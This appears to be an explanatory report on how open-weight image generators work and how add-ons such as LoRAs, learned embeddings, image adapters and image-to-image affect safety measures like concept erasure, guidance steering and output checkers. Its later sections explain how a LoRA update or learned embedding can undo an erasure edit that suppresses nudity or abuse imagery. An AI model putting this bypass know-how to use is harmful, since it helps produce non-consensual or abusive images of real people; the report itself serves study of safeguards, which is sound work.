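# How LoRAs, image adapters and image-to-image pipelines affect safety measures in open-weight image generators

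## The parts of an open image generator and the files people add to it

An open-weight image generator is a program that draws pictures from written descriptions and whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that determine what the program can draw. The developer sets them by training the program on a large collection of pictures. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, made these generators popular. Companies in the United States, Europe and China have since published dozens more, including some that make video.

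Developers usually take precautions before they publish a model, by filtering the training pictures, editing the weights to remove unwanted content, and packaging the model with software that blocks some finished images. Users then build on the published model (the base model) with add-ons, which are files or extra inputs made after release that change what it produces. Most add-ons have ordinary uses, such as imitating a drawing style, but some help people make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), here meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Even an add-on with a harmless purpose can undo a precaution if it alters or bypasses the part of the generator that the precaution depends on.

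### From prompt to picture

Most open image generators are latent diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a coherent picture emerges. Most diffusion models work in a compressed "latent space" rather than directly on pixels, because that takes less computing, according to a University of Virginia guide (2026). The latent is a small grid of numbers that represents the whole picture.

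*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how the parts of Stable Diffusion fit together. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The denoiser takes in a noisy latent, the number of the current step and the text embedding, and estimates the noise in the latent. The software subtracts some of that estimate from the latent and runs the denoiser again, usually a few dozen times. An image decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels.

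The denoiser learns to do this from captioned pictures. An image encoder, the decoder's counterpart, compresses each picture into a latent, and the training program mixes in a known amount of noise. The program then adjusts the denoiser's weights so that it identifies that noise more accurately. Because the denoiser trains on noisy versions of real pictures, it can also start partway through the process, from a photograph that somebody has encoded and mixed with some noise.

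The text has its effect inside the denoiser, through layers known as cross-attention. In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through several levels and then enlarges it again, and cross-attention layers sit at each level. Each one computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=hW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

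Here $h$ holds the picture's features at that layer, with one row for each position in the grid, and $c$ is the text embedding, with one row for each token. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of trained weights. As *Separate-and-Enhance* (2023) describes, the queries $Q$ come from the picture and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, so $h$ is multiplied by $W_Q$, and $c$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$. $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped, and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position in the picture then receives a blend of the tokens' values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. For each token, the weights also form a map of where it influences the picture.

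Two features of this layer matter for safety. First, it ties words to visual content in a few identifiable matrices, which makes them a natural target for concept erasure, which means editing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Second, $c$ in the formula does not have to be text. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design as a way for diffusion models to accept many kinds of input, and describes one version trained on language and another on scene layouts. Add-ons that feed a picture into the denoiser also use cross-attention to do so.

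How strongly the prompt counts is a separate matter, which the software settles at every step with a formula called classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

In this line, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, $c$ is again the text embedding, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, $s$ is the guidance strength, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the estimate the software uses. The denoiser runs once with the prompt and once without, and the software amplifies the difference between the two estimates. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the need for the separate image classifier that an older method used to steer the picture, by training one network both with and without the condition.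 At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that values above 1 push the result away from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. In the basic design, $s$ is set in the surrounding program and isn't part of the weights, so whoever runs the program chooses it.

### What the user controls when weights are open

A generated picture depends on the weights, the inputs, and the software that connects them. A hosted service keeps all three on its own machines, and its customers only send prompts or pictures and receive pictures back. The company can refuse a request, inspect the result with an output checker (a classifier that blocks some finished images), close an account, or replace the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall that copy, and the person who has it controls all three parts. That person can change the weights,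 give the denoiser inputs that no text encoder produced, and decide which checks run.

People with access to the software can change what a generator produces without changing its weights, for good or bad ends. *Attend-and-Excite*, for example, adjusts the latent during denoising so that a prompt naming two animals does not produce a picture of only one.

Many companies now release a model's weights and also sell access to the model through their own servers. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, does both with H3-Image, whose weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). Checks that run only on a company's servers don't apply to people who run the model on their own computers. Running a model locally no longer requires special equipment, either. Black Forest Labs, a German developer, reports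 in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) that its model of that name runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory.

Some arrangements fall between a hosted service and a fully open release. Black Forest Labs sells its newer FLUX 3.1 Image as a hosted service, but companies can also license FLUX weights, train them further on their own products or visual style and run the result on their own machines, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). The developer then knows who holds the weights and has a contract with them. Developers can also release only part of a model. MiniMax published its video model H3 without the module for the highest resolution and the one that translates prompts and reference material into a structured form, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. The licence for H3 permits commercial use only by companies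 with under $20 million in revenue. Such a term gives the developer grounds for a legal claim but doesn't limit what the files can do on someone's computer.

### Add-ons sorted by the part they touch

Add-ons differ in how they enter the process, and the differences decide which precautions they can disturb.

| Add-on | Part it touches | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | The weights | A small file holds changes to the weights, which the software adds to the base model. |
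| Learned embedding | The text input | A new vector, which a user has trained on example pictures, enters alongside the vectors for ordinary words. |
| Image-prompt adapter, such as IP-Adapter | A branch beside the text route | An extra encoder and extra attention layers feed a picture's features to the denoiser, so that the picture acts as a prompt. |
| Control network, such as ControlNet | A branch beside the denoiser | A second network processes a pose, outline or depth map and adds its signals to the denoiser's, so that the output follows the map. |
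| Image-to-image | The starting point | The software encodes an existing picture, adds some noise and has the denoiser continue from there. |

Only the LoRA alters the base model's weights. The other four can change the output a great deal without changing any parameter the developer published, so inspecting the weights alone is not enough to determine what a given set-up will produce. Users also combine add-ons, such as a LoRA for the drawing style with a control network for the pose.

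LoRAs circulate most easily because they are small. The generator weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein take up 11.2 GB at standard precision, and a LoRA for a model of that kind is usually a small fraction of that size. But a LoRA depends on its base model, because its numbers are corrections to particular matrices and are meaningless when added to a model of a different shape. Collections of LoRAs therefore build up around particular base models, which gives people a reason to keep using an old model after better ones appear.

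### What people use them for

Illustrators and studios want a character to look the same from one picture to the next, which a text prompt alone seldom achieves. A LoRA trained on drawings of the character does this, and an image-prompt adapter does it less exactly from one reference picture. A LoRA that reproduces a real person's appearance is called a likeness LoRA. An actor might commission one for a film, but a stranger might also make one without the person's permission. Designers use control networks to set a layout before they decide on anything else. People use image-to-image to repair damaged photographs, turn a sketch into a finished picture, or improve a picture the model has just made. Stability AI built that last use into SDXL, its larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a second model that refines the first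 one's output by image-to-image.

Developers encourage people to build on their models. Black Forest Labs published a version of FLUX 3 Image Klein specifically for further training, and outside software supported LoRA training for it from the day of release. The company advertises FLUX 3.1 Image for uses that include storyboards with consistent characters and virtual try-on for shoppers. The Decoder notes that people can train H3's open weights on their own footage, characters or visual style.

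People can build on many base models. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks generators by having people choose between pairs of pictures, had 165 entries at the end of September 2026, nearly 50 of them labelled open-weights. Several of those are variants of one another, and the list includes only models the firm has chosen to test. It does not count LoRAs or other add-ons.

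### Transformers and built-in image input

Transformers, the type of network that also underlies language models, have largely replaced the U-Net. Qwen-Image, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2025, is a "multimodal diffusion transformer" with 20 billion parameters. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, traces this design to Stable Diffusion 3. Such models typically process the text and the picture in the same attention layers, whereas a U-Net handles the text in separate cross-attention layers. Video models have made the same change. 鹭羽 (2026), in *114B参数、6B激活，Sand.ai刚刚把全球首个千亿MoE视频生成模型开源了*, describes how text, video and sound exchange information without cross-attention, in every self-attention layer of MAGI-2-preview, an open model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai. A safety edit designed for the text matrices of a U-Net has no exact counterpart in these models, so the edit's developer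 has to work out again where to apply it.

A few recent models do not use diffusion. *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes one, Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights were released on 25 November 2026 under a licence for non-commercial research and evaluation. The model produces visual tokens in sequence, much as a language model produces words, and a decoder turns them into an image. It does not start from a noisy latent, so image-to-image as described in the table does not apply to it.

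The larger change for add-ons is that base models now do much of what once required a separate file. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) describes a single model that both creates and edits pictures. FLUX 3 Image Klein takes up to 10 reference images and lets the user draw boxes to show where things should go. H3-Image takes up to 16 references. A person who wants to put a given face into a new scene may need no adapter with such a model, and in that case removing every adapter from a model-sharing site would not affect them. However, because the ability is built into the model, its developer could test and restrict it before release, which isn't possible with an adapter that someone else makes later.

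### The leading open models of late 2026

Qwen-Image-2.1 has the best claim to first place among open image models. Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by visitors' votes, listed it as the best open model in its art category on 29 November. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open models and 18th overall, with a rating of 1035 against 1195 for the leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means voters would prefer Qwen-Image-2.1's picture to the leader's a little under 30% of the time. But Black Forest Labs' own evaluations put its FLUX 3 Image Klein, with 5.6 billion parameters, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1, with 7 billion. That comparison predates H3-Image, which came out in November and ranked 25th of 88 models on Arena.

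MiniMax's H3 leads in video. The 33-billion-parameter model accepts text, pictures, video clips and sound together. It scores 1159 on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, ahead of Pika's H3 Flex at 1124 and Lightricks' LTX-2.5 models at about 939. H3 and Hyperflow H3 are nearly level on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks models on animating a still picture, the video equivalent of image-to-image. Sand.ai's full MAGI-2 may soon displace them. It topped the overall picture-to-video ranking, which includes closed models, in November, and the company said at launch that it planned to release the weights as soon as possible, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

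Research on safeguards has not kept up with these releases. Much of the published work on concept erasure tests the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last of the 165 entries in the Artificial Analysis image ranking, where voters would prefer a picture from Qwen-Image-2.1 about 29 times in 30. The old model still matters because it runs on modest hardware and people have been making add-ons for it for years. But a result from a small U-Net with separate cross-attention layers is weaker evidence about a transformer that takes ten reference pictures at once.

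## What developers change to keep unwanted content out

Developers can leave unwanted pictures out of the training data, change the weights after training, steer the denoiser during image generation, refuse certain prompts, and block certain finished pictures. The first two measures shape the weights, so they are part of what people download. The other three are code that runs alongside the weights, and they work only if whoever operates the generator runs it.

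### Filtering the training pictures

Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters that remove unsafe images from the training data of the Stable Diffusion versions the company developed alone. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from its training data, according to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that combats online abuse, to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company explains that a model may reproduce harmful features from its training pictures or combine lawful features into an unlawful picture.

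Filtering the training images works the same way no matter who runs the model, as long as nobody trains it further. But it has to happen before training, so a developer who finds a problem afterwards must retrain the model from scratch. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that Stability AI used 150,000 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images. They still found exposed body parts in its output about half as often as in version 1.4's.

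### Training a model away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes a finished model, using only the name of the unwanted concept. Suppose the concept $c$ is "Van Gogh". ESD aims for a new model $\theta$ that produces a picture $x$ less often the more strongly the original model $\theta^*$ associates that picture with Van Gogh:

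$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces $x$, $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ counts as a Van Gogh, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Taking the gradient then gives the direction in which small changes to the picture make it more probable:

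$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Since $P(c)$ does not depend on the picture, its gradient is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr]$$

A denoiser does not output these gradients, but a statistical result known as Tweedie's formula shows that its noise estimates are proportional to them, with the sign reversed. Replacing each gradient with the matching estimate gives the training target, and ESD minimises the squared distance to it:

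$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\Bigl\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)]\bigr)\Bigr\|_2^2$$

The term in square brackets is the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but multiplied by $-\eta$ instead of $s$. If the original model's estimate at some point is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", then $\eta=1$ sets the target at −0.1, so the name lowers the estimate by 0.3 instead of raising it by 0.3.

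During training, a frozen copy of the original model produces both estimates from partly generated images made by the model being edited. Developers don't need to collect examples of the unwanted content, which helps when possessing those examples would be illegal.

The effect of erasing a concept depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, so it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name and hardly changes other painters' styles. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and removes parts of the style whatever the prompt says, even from images in other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, because a model can produce nudity when the prompt does not mention it. They also wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, but later tests, including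 some of their own, contradict that.

### Editing the text matrices directly

ESD needs a training run. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces that run with a formula that takes less than a minute to apply. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the cross-attention matrices that act on the text. The developer lists concepts to erase, each with a harmless substitute, and concepts to preserve. The substitute for "Van Gogh" could be "art", and the substitute for nudity is an empty prompt.

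The new matrix $W$ should give each erased concept the output that the old matrix gave its substitute, and leave the preserved concepts alone. With embeddings written as columns, so that the matrix stands on the left, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\bigl\|We_i-W^{\text{old}}u_i\bigr\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\bigl\|(W-W^{\text{old}})\,p_j\bigr\|^2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of an erased concept, $u_i$ that of its substitute and $p_j$ that of a preserved concept. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

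$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}u_ie_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}p_jp_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}e_ie_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}p_jp_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

A toy case shows what this does. Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of several hundred, with "art" at (1, 0), "Van Gogh" at (1, 1) and "Monet" at (1, −1), and suppose the old matrix left every embedding unchanged. Erasing Van Gogh and preserving Monet gives

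$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends "Van Gogh" to (1, 0), the old output for "art", and still sends "Monet" to (1, −1). But "art", which is on neither list, moves from (1, 0) to (1, −½). Without Monet on the second list, the matrix on the right would have no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that UCE's objective has another term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

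Real embeddings have more room to keep concepts apart, but the side effects of erasing them still build up. Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some of their styles from a model and preserved the rest. After 100 erasures, the images matched their prompts almost as well as before, scoring 30.1 against the original model's 31.3. After 500, the score fell to 21.1, and a standard measure of distance from real photographs rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

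Like filtering, ESD and UCE work on anyone's computer as long as nobody changes the published weights. These two methods also depend on the unwanted content reaching the denoiser through the route the developer edited.

### Steering away or destroying

If an edited model draws something else when asked for a church, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the link between the word and that ability. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). The usual test, which is to type the concept's name, cannot distinguish them.

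The team, which included two of the researchers behind ESD and UCE, applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They tested UCE, the two versions of ESD and four other methods. RECE repeats a closed-form edit against embeddings that still produce the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to become worse at drawing the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them.

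A classifier then checked each picture for the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures that contained it under three conditions, and the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts (higher is better).

| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
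| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven appear to work on plain prompts. But when a user adds a learned embedding, which supplies a new vector in place of a word, the concept reappears in 71.2% of the pictures from a model edited with UCE and in only 6.3% of those from a model edited with STEREO. Most of what the UCE model needs to draw the concept must still be in its weights, rather than being supplied by the embedding, because the same kind of embedding has almost no effect on a model edited with gradient ascent.

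STEREO is resistant but does more damage to unrelated concepts than UCE does. The classifier's accuracy on those concepts is 52.8% for STEREO and 75.0% for UCE. The methods that best resist the embedding also do the most damage to other concepts, probably because concepts share shapes, colours and textures, and an edit strong enough to remove these from one concept also removes them from others that share them. Lu and colleagues point out that even the ideal outcome is unclear, since nobody has settled whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken the style of Edvard Munch.

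Two further tests gave the edited models part of a picture. In the inpainting test, the team covered part of an image of the erased concept and had the model fill the gap. The model edited with the task-vector method, which had withstood the learned embedding, still filled in recognisable pieces of *The Starry Night*. The classifier's figures are of little use here because they cover the whole image, including the part left uncovered. A more informative score, which measures how well the filled area alone matches the concept's name, was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 after UCE and 22.7 after STEREO. Inpainting can show that a model responds to visual cues even when it doesn't respond to the name, but a model might also continue the surrounding brushstrokes without retaining much about Van Gogh.

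In the partial-completion test, the original model carried out the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The table shows the results after ten. The test shows whether a model can still render a concept once something other than the prompt has begun to shape the picture. STEREO looks weaker here than against the learned embedding, and its rate rises from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten. The original model's steps account for part of any recognisable result, but they were not enough to produce one with the model edited by gradient ascent. The results are a concern for add-ons because image-to-image also begins from a partly formed picture.

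The team also tracked what replaced each concept as the edits grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt. This fits the distinction between methods that destroy a concept and methods that steer away from it, though STEREO and task vectors do not fit clearly into either group. The study is also limited to concrete objects and painting styles on one old model.

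### Erasure on transformer models

Newer generators do not meet the assumptions behind ESD and UCE. Many process text and image together and use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction between noise and image instead of the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for reasons like these.

That conclusion is out of date. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, adapted ESD by putting the predicted direction into the training target, and moved UCE's edit to the layers that first receive the text. They also tested EraseAnything, which was made for flow-matching models and stores its edit in a LoRA. The table shows the percentage of pictures from 1,000 explicit prompts in which the NudeNet detector found nudity.

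| Model | No edit | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 18.5 | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 32.3 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| FLUX Dev | 25.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 21.1 | not tested |
| FLUX Schnell | 23.5 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 4.6 |

ESD transfers well to the two full-length models, FLUX Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but UCE transfers poorly. ESD and EraseAnything leave roughly two to three times as much nudity with Turbo and Schnell, which produce a picture in one to four steps instead of several dozen. This is a practical problem because developers offer fast models for use on ordinary computers.

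ESD's formula may explain why. It locates the concept from the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates, but developers of fast models usually train guidance into the prompted estimate, which distorts that difference. Ziv and Sharif compared the direction of this difference in fast and full-length models, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They measured 0.30 between Turbo and Large, and 0.07 between Schnell and Dev. Small weight changes also affect fast models more than full-length ones.

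The researchers' own method, DICE, keeps the edited model close to a frozen copy and trains it evenly across noise levels. It performed best of the methods they tested on fast models, but a second detector still flagged 43% of the pictures from the edited Turbo model. When the researchers used prompts optimised to defeat erasure, NudeNet flagged 12% to 50% of the pictures from the three fast models edited with DICE, depending on the model.

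*FlowErase-RL* (2026) rewards the model during training when a detector classifies its pictures as safe and when they match a harmless version of the prompt. Its unsafe rate on FLUX Schnell was 8.8%, compared with 69.6% for ESD and 59.8% for EraseAnything on the same test. The paper attributes the older methods' failure to FLUX's architecture, but ESD did well on FLUX Dev in Ziv and Sharif's tests, so the changes that make Schnell fast are probably part of the explanation.

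In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace the layer that passes text into the generator with a trained substitute, called a transcoder, that splits the text signal into separate features. They then redirect the features for an unwanted concept to those of an empty prompt. The method, called BLOCK, also works on Infinity, which produces tokens in sequence instead of using diffusion. On FLUX Dev, 93.2% of pictures no longer showed the erased object with BLOCK, compared with 87.5% with UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed objects more often (84.5% compared with 68.0%), but BLOCK preserved other objects better.

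The paper's style results for FLUX need more caution. BLOCK scores 88.6% and UCE 67.4%, but the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited model's pictures, so the unedited model would score about 68%. Kumar and colleagues also describe BLOCK as persistent even when users have the weights, but their robustness tests vary the prompts, not the weights.

Black Forest Labs makes similar edits to its own models, fine-tuning them in several rounds to suppress sexual images of real people and of children, whether the request comes as text or as an uploaded picture. Cinder, an outside testing firm, ran nearly 4,000 prompts on the FLUX.2 family and on competing open models. Failures fell by 77% to 98% between earlier checkpoints and the released ones. Black Forest Labs also expects its edits to make the models harder to alter with LoRAs or other fine-tuning. That is plausible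 but untested, and Cinder's evaluation did not cover it.

### Steering during generation

A developer can also leave the weights alone and correct each picture as the denoiser produces it. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third term to the guidance formula. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a version equivalent to

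$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]-\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_n)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

where $c_p$ is the user's prompt, $c_n$ describes unwanted content, and $\mu$ adjusts the strength of the correction to the prompt. SLD subtracts at every step roughly what ESD trains into the weights. A related method, SAFREE, alters the prompt's embedding instead, shifting words that lie too close to a set of unsafe ones.

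Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, intervene in the cross-attention values. An earlier method, AdaVD, removed the part of each value vector $v$ that points along the unwanted concept's vector $t$. That vector also contains features the concept shares with others, such as the general look of a cartoon. Their method, CARE, therefore removes a different direction,

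$$d=\Bigl(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Bigr)^{-1}t$$

where the rows of $B$ hold the vectors of $M$ concepts to keep. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that those concepts have in common, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects them more. When the researchers erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a measure of unwanted change in pictures of Mickey Mouse was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD. It was 118 with MACE, a method that edits the model in advance. Protecting neighbours has a cost, however. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did.

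Steering and erasure can interfere with each other. SLD needs the model to react to the words in $c_n$, and erasure suppresses that reaction, so the third term has little left to subtract. Shin and colleagues tested this on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with DUO, an erasure method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. One edited version blocked 93% of 95 adversarial prompts for nudity on its own, but only 84% with SAFREE added. With a lightly edited model, however, adding SLD raised the success rate in blocking violent prompts from 19% to 58%, though it also changed the pictures more.

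All of these corrections are part of the program that runs the denoiser, so a company that hosts a model can apply them for every customer. When people run the model themselves, the software they choose determines which corrections apply.

### Prompt filters and output checkers

A prompt filter checks the prompt before the generator starts. It may be a list of forbidden words, or a language model that judges or rewrites the text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) cites ORES, which rewrites risky prompts, and GuardT2I, which uses a language model to detect prompts written to get past other defences. Such filters check only text, so they can miss unwanted content that comes from a reference picture or a LoRA, because the prompt itself may be ordinary.

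An output checker examines the finished picture, so in principle it works regardless of which add-on was used. According to Ziv and Sharif, the checker that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion turns the picture into an embedding, compares it with stored embeddings of unsafe concepts, and flags the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. The software then returns a black image in place of the flagged picture.

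Setting those thresholds is a matter of judgement. This checker flagged 54% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from the same 1,000 prompts, and NudeNet flagged 24%. The two agree on which models are safer, but a company's choice between them would greatly change how many pictures it blocked.

Both kinds of filter are separate programs, so they constrain users only when someone else runs them. Black Forest Labs reports that standard filters could stop nearly all the failures that remained in FLUX.2 after its training. The company supplies filters with its open models, and the licences for the most capable ones require operators to use filters. On its page for one of the smaller FLUX.2 models, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA tells users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. However, Black Forest Labs released that model under Apache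 2.0, a general software licence that doesn't require them.

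## LoRA files and the return of erased content

Most people who add a LoRA want a drawing style or a character and have no interest in the content the developer removed. The LoRA can still restore some of that content because it changes the weights that ESD, UCE and similar erasure methods edit.

### What a LoRA file holds

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method for language models, to avoid storing a full copy of a model for every task. They froze the original weights and trained a small correction to each matrix they wanted to adapt:

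$$W'=W+sBA$$

$W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the one the software uses, and $s$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ is $768 \times 320$, then $B$ is $768 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 320$, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The number $r$, called the rank, is small.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, text vectors are 768 numbers long and the first block works with 320 channels, according to the layer sizes in Ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*. $W_K$ in that block therefore has 768 × 320 = 245,760 entries. At rank 4, $B$ has 3,072 entries and $A$ has 1,280, so the LoRA file stores 4,352 numbers for this matrix, less than 2% as many as the original.

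A rank-4 update stores fewer numbers, but it responds to only four directions among the text vectors. Multiplying a text vector by $B$ reduces its 768 numbers to four, and $A$ expands those four into 320. Such a low rank is often enough. In one of Hu and colleagues' set-ups for GPT-3, LoRA shrank the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to reduce the model's error on the new examples, while $W$ stays fixed. Afterwards the software can keep the correction $BA$ separate, or add it to $W$ and save the result as ordinary weights. Subtracting $BA$ from these merged weights recovers $W$.

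Users can also choose $s$. *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) presents a library of such methods for Stable Diffusion and points out that people can rescale an update, combine it with others, or apply it to a different base model from the one its creator used. The creator therefore cannot know which weights $W$ another user will apply the update to.

### How an update can cancel an edit

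Suppose a developer has changed the matrix $W_0$ by adding a safety edit $E$. With a LoRA on top, the software uses

$$W'=W_0+E+sBA$$

The denoiser multiplies its input by the summed weights, so it makes no difference which part came from the developer. Wherever the LoRA update $sBA$ points in the opposite direction to the erasure edit $E$, the two offset each other.

In the toy case from the previous section, erasing Van Gogh while preserving Monet amounted to adding

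$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

which moved "Van Gogh" from (1, 1) to (1, 0). A LoRA whose product $BA$ has ½ in place of each −½ is the exact opposite of this edit. At full strength it sends "Van Gogh" back to (1, 1), and at half strength to (1, ½).

A LoRA's low rank does not prevent this, because the edit also has low rank. Both non-zero entries of $E$ are in one row, so $E$ has rank one. In general, UCE's update to each matrix has a rank no greater than the number of erased concepts.

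When someone trains a LoRA on watercolours with no intention of reversing the edit, training will move the weights towards the opposite of $E$ only if that reduces the error on the watercolours. Whether it does depends on how the edit affected watercolours.

### Several LoRAs at once

When a user loads several LoRAs, the software adds all of them:

$$W'=W_0+E+\sum_k s_kB_kA_k$$

In the toy case, two LoRAs that each moved "Van Gogh" halfway back would together restore it completely. Testing each file alone would miss this, and nobody can test every combination. A collection of 100 LoRAs contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and the strength of each LoRA can also vary.

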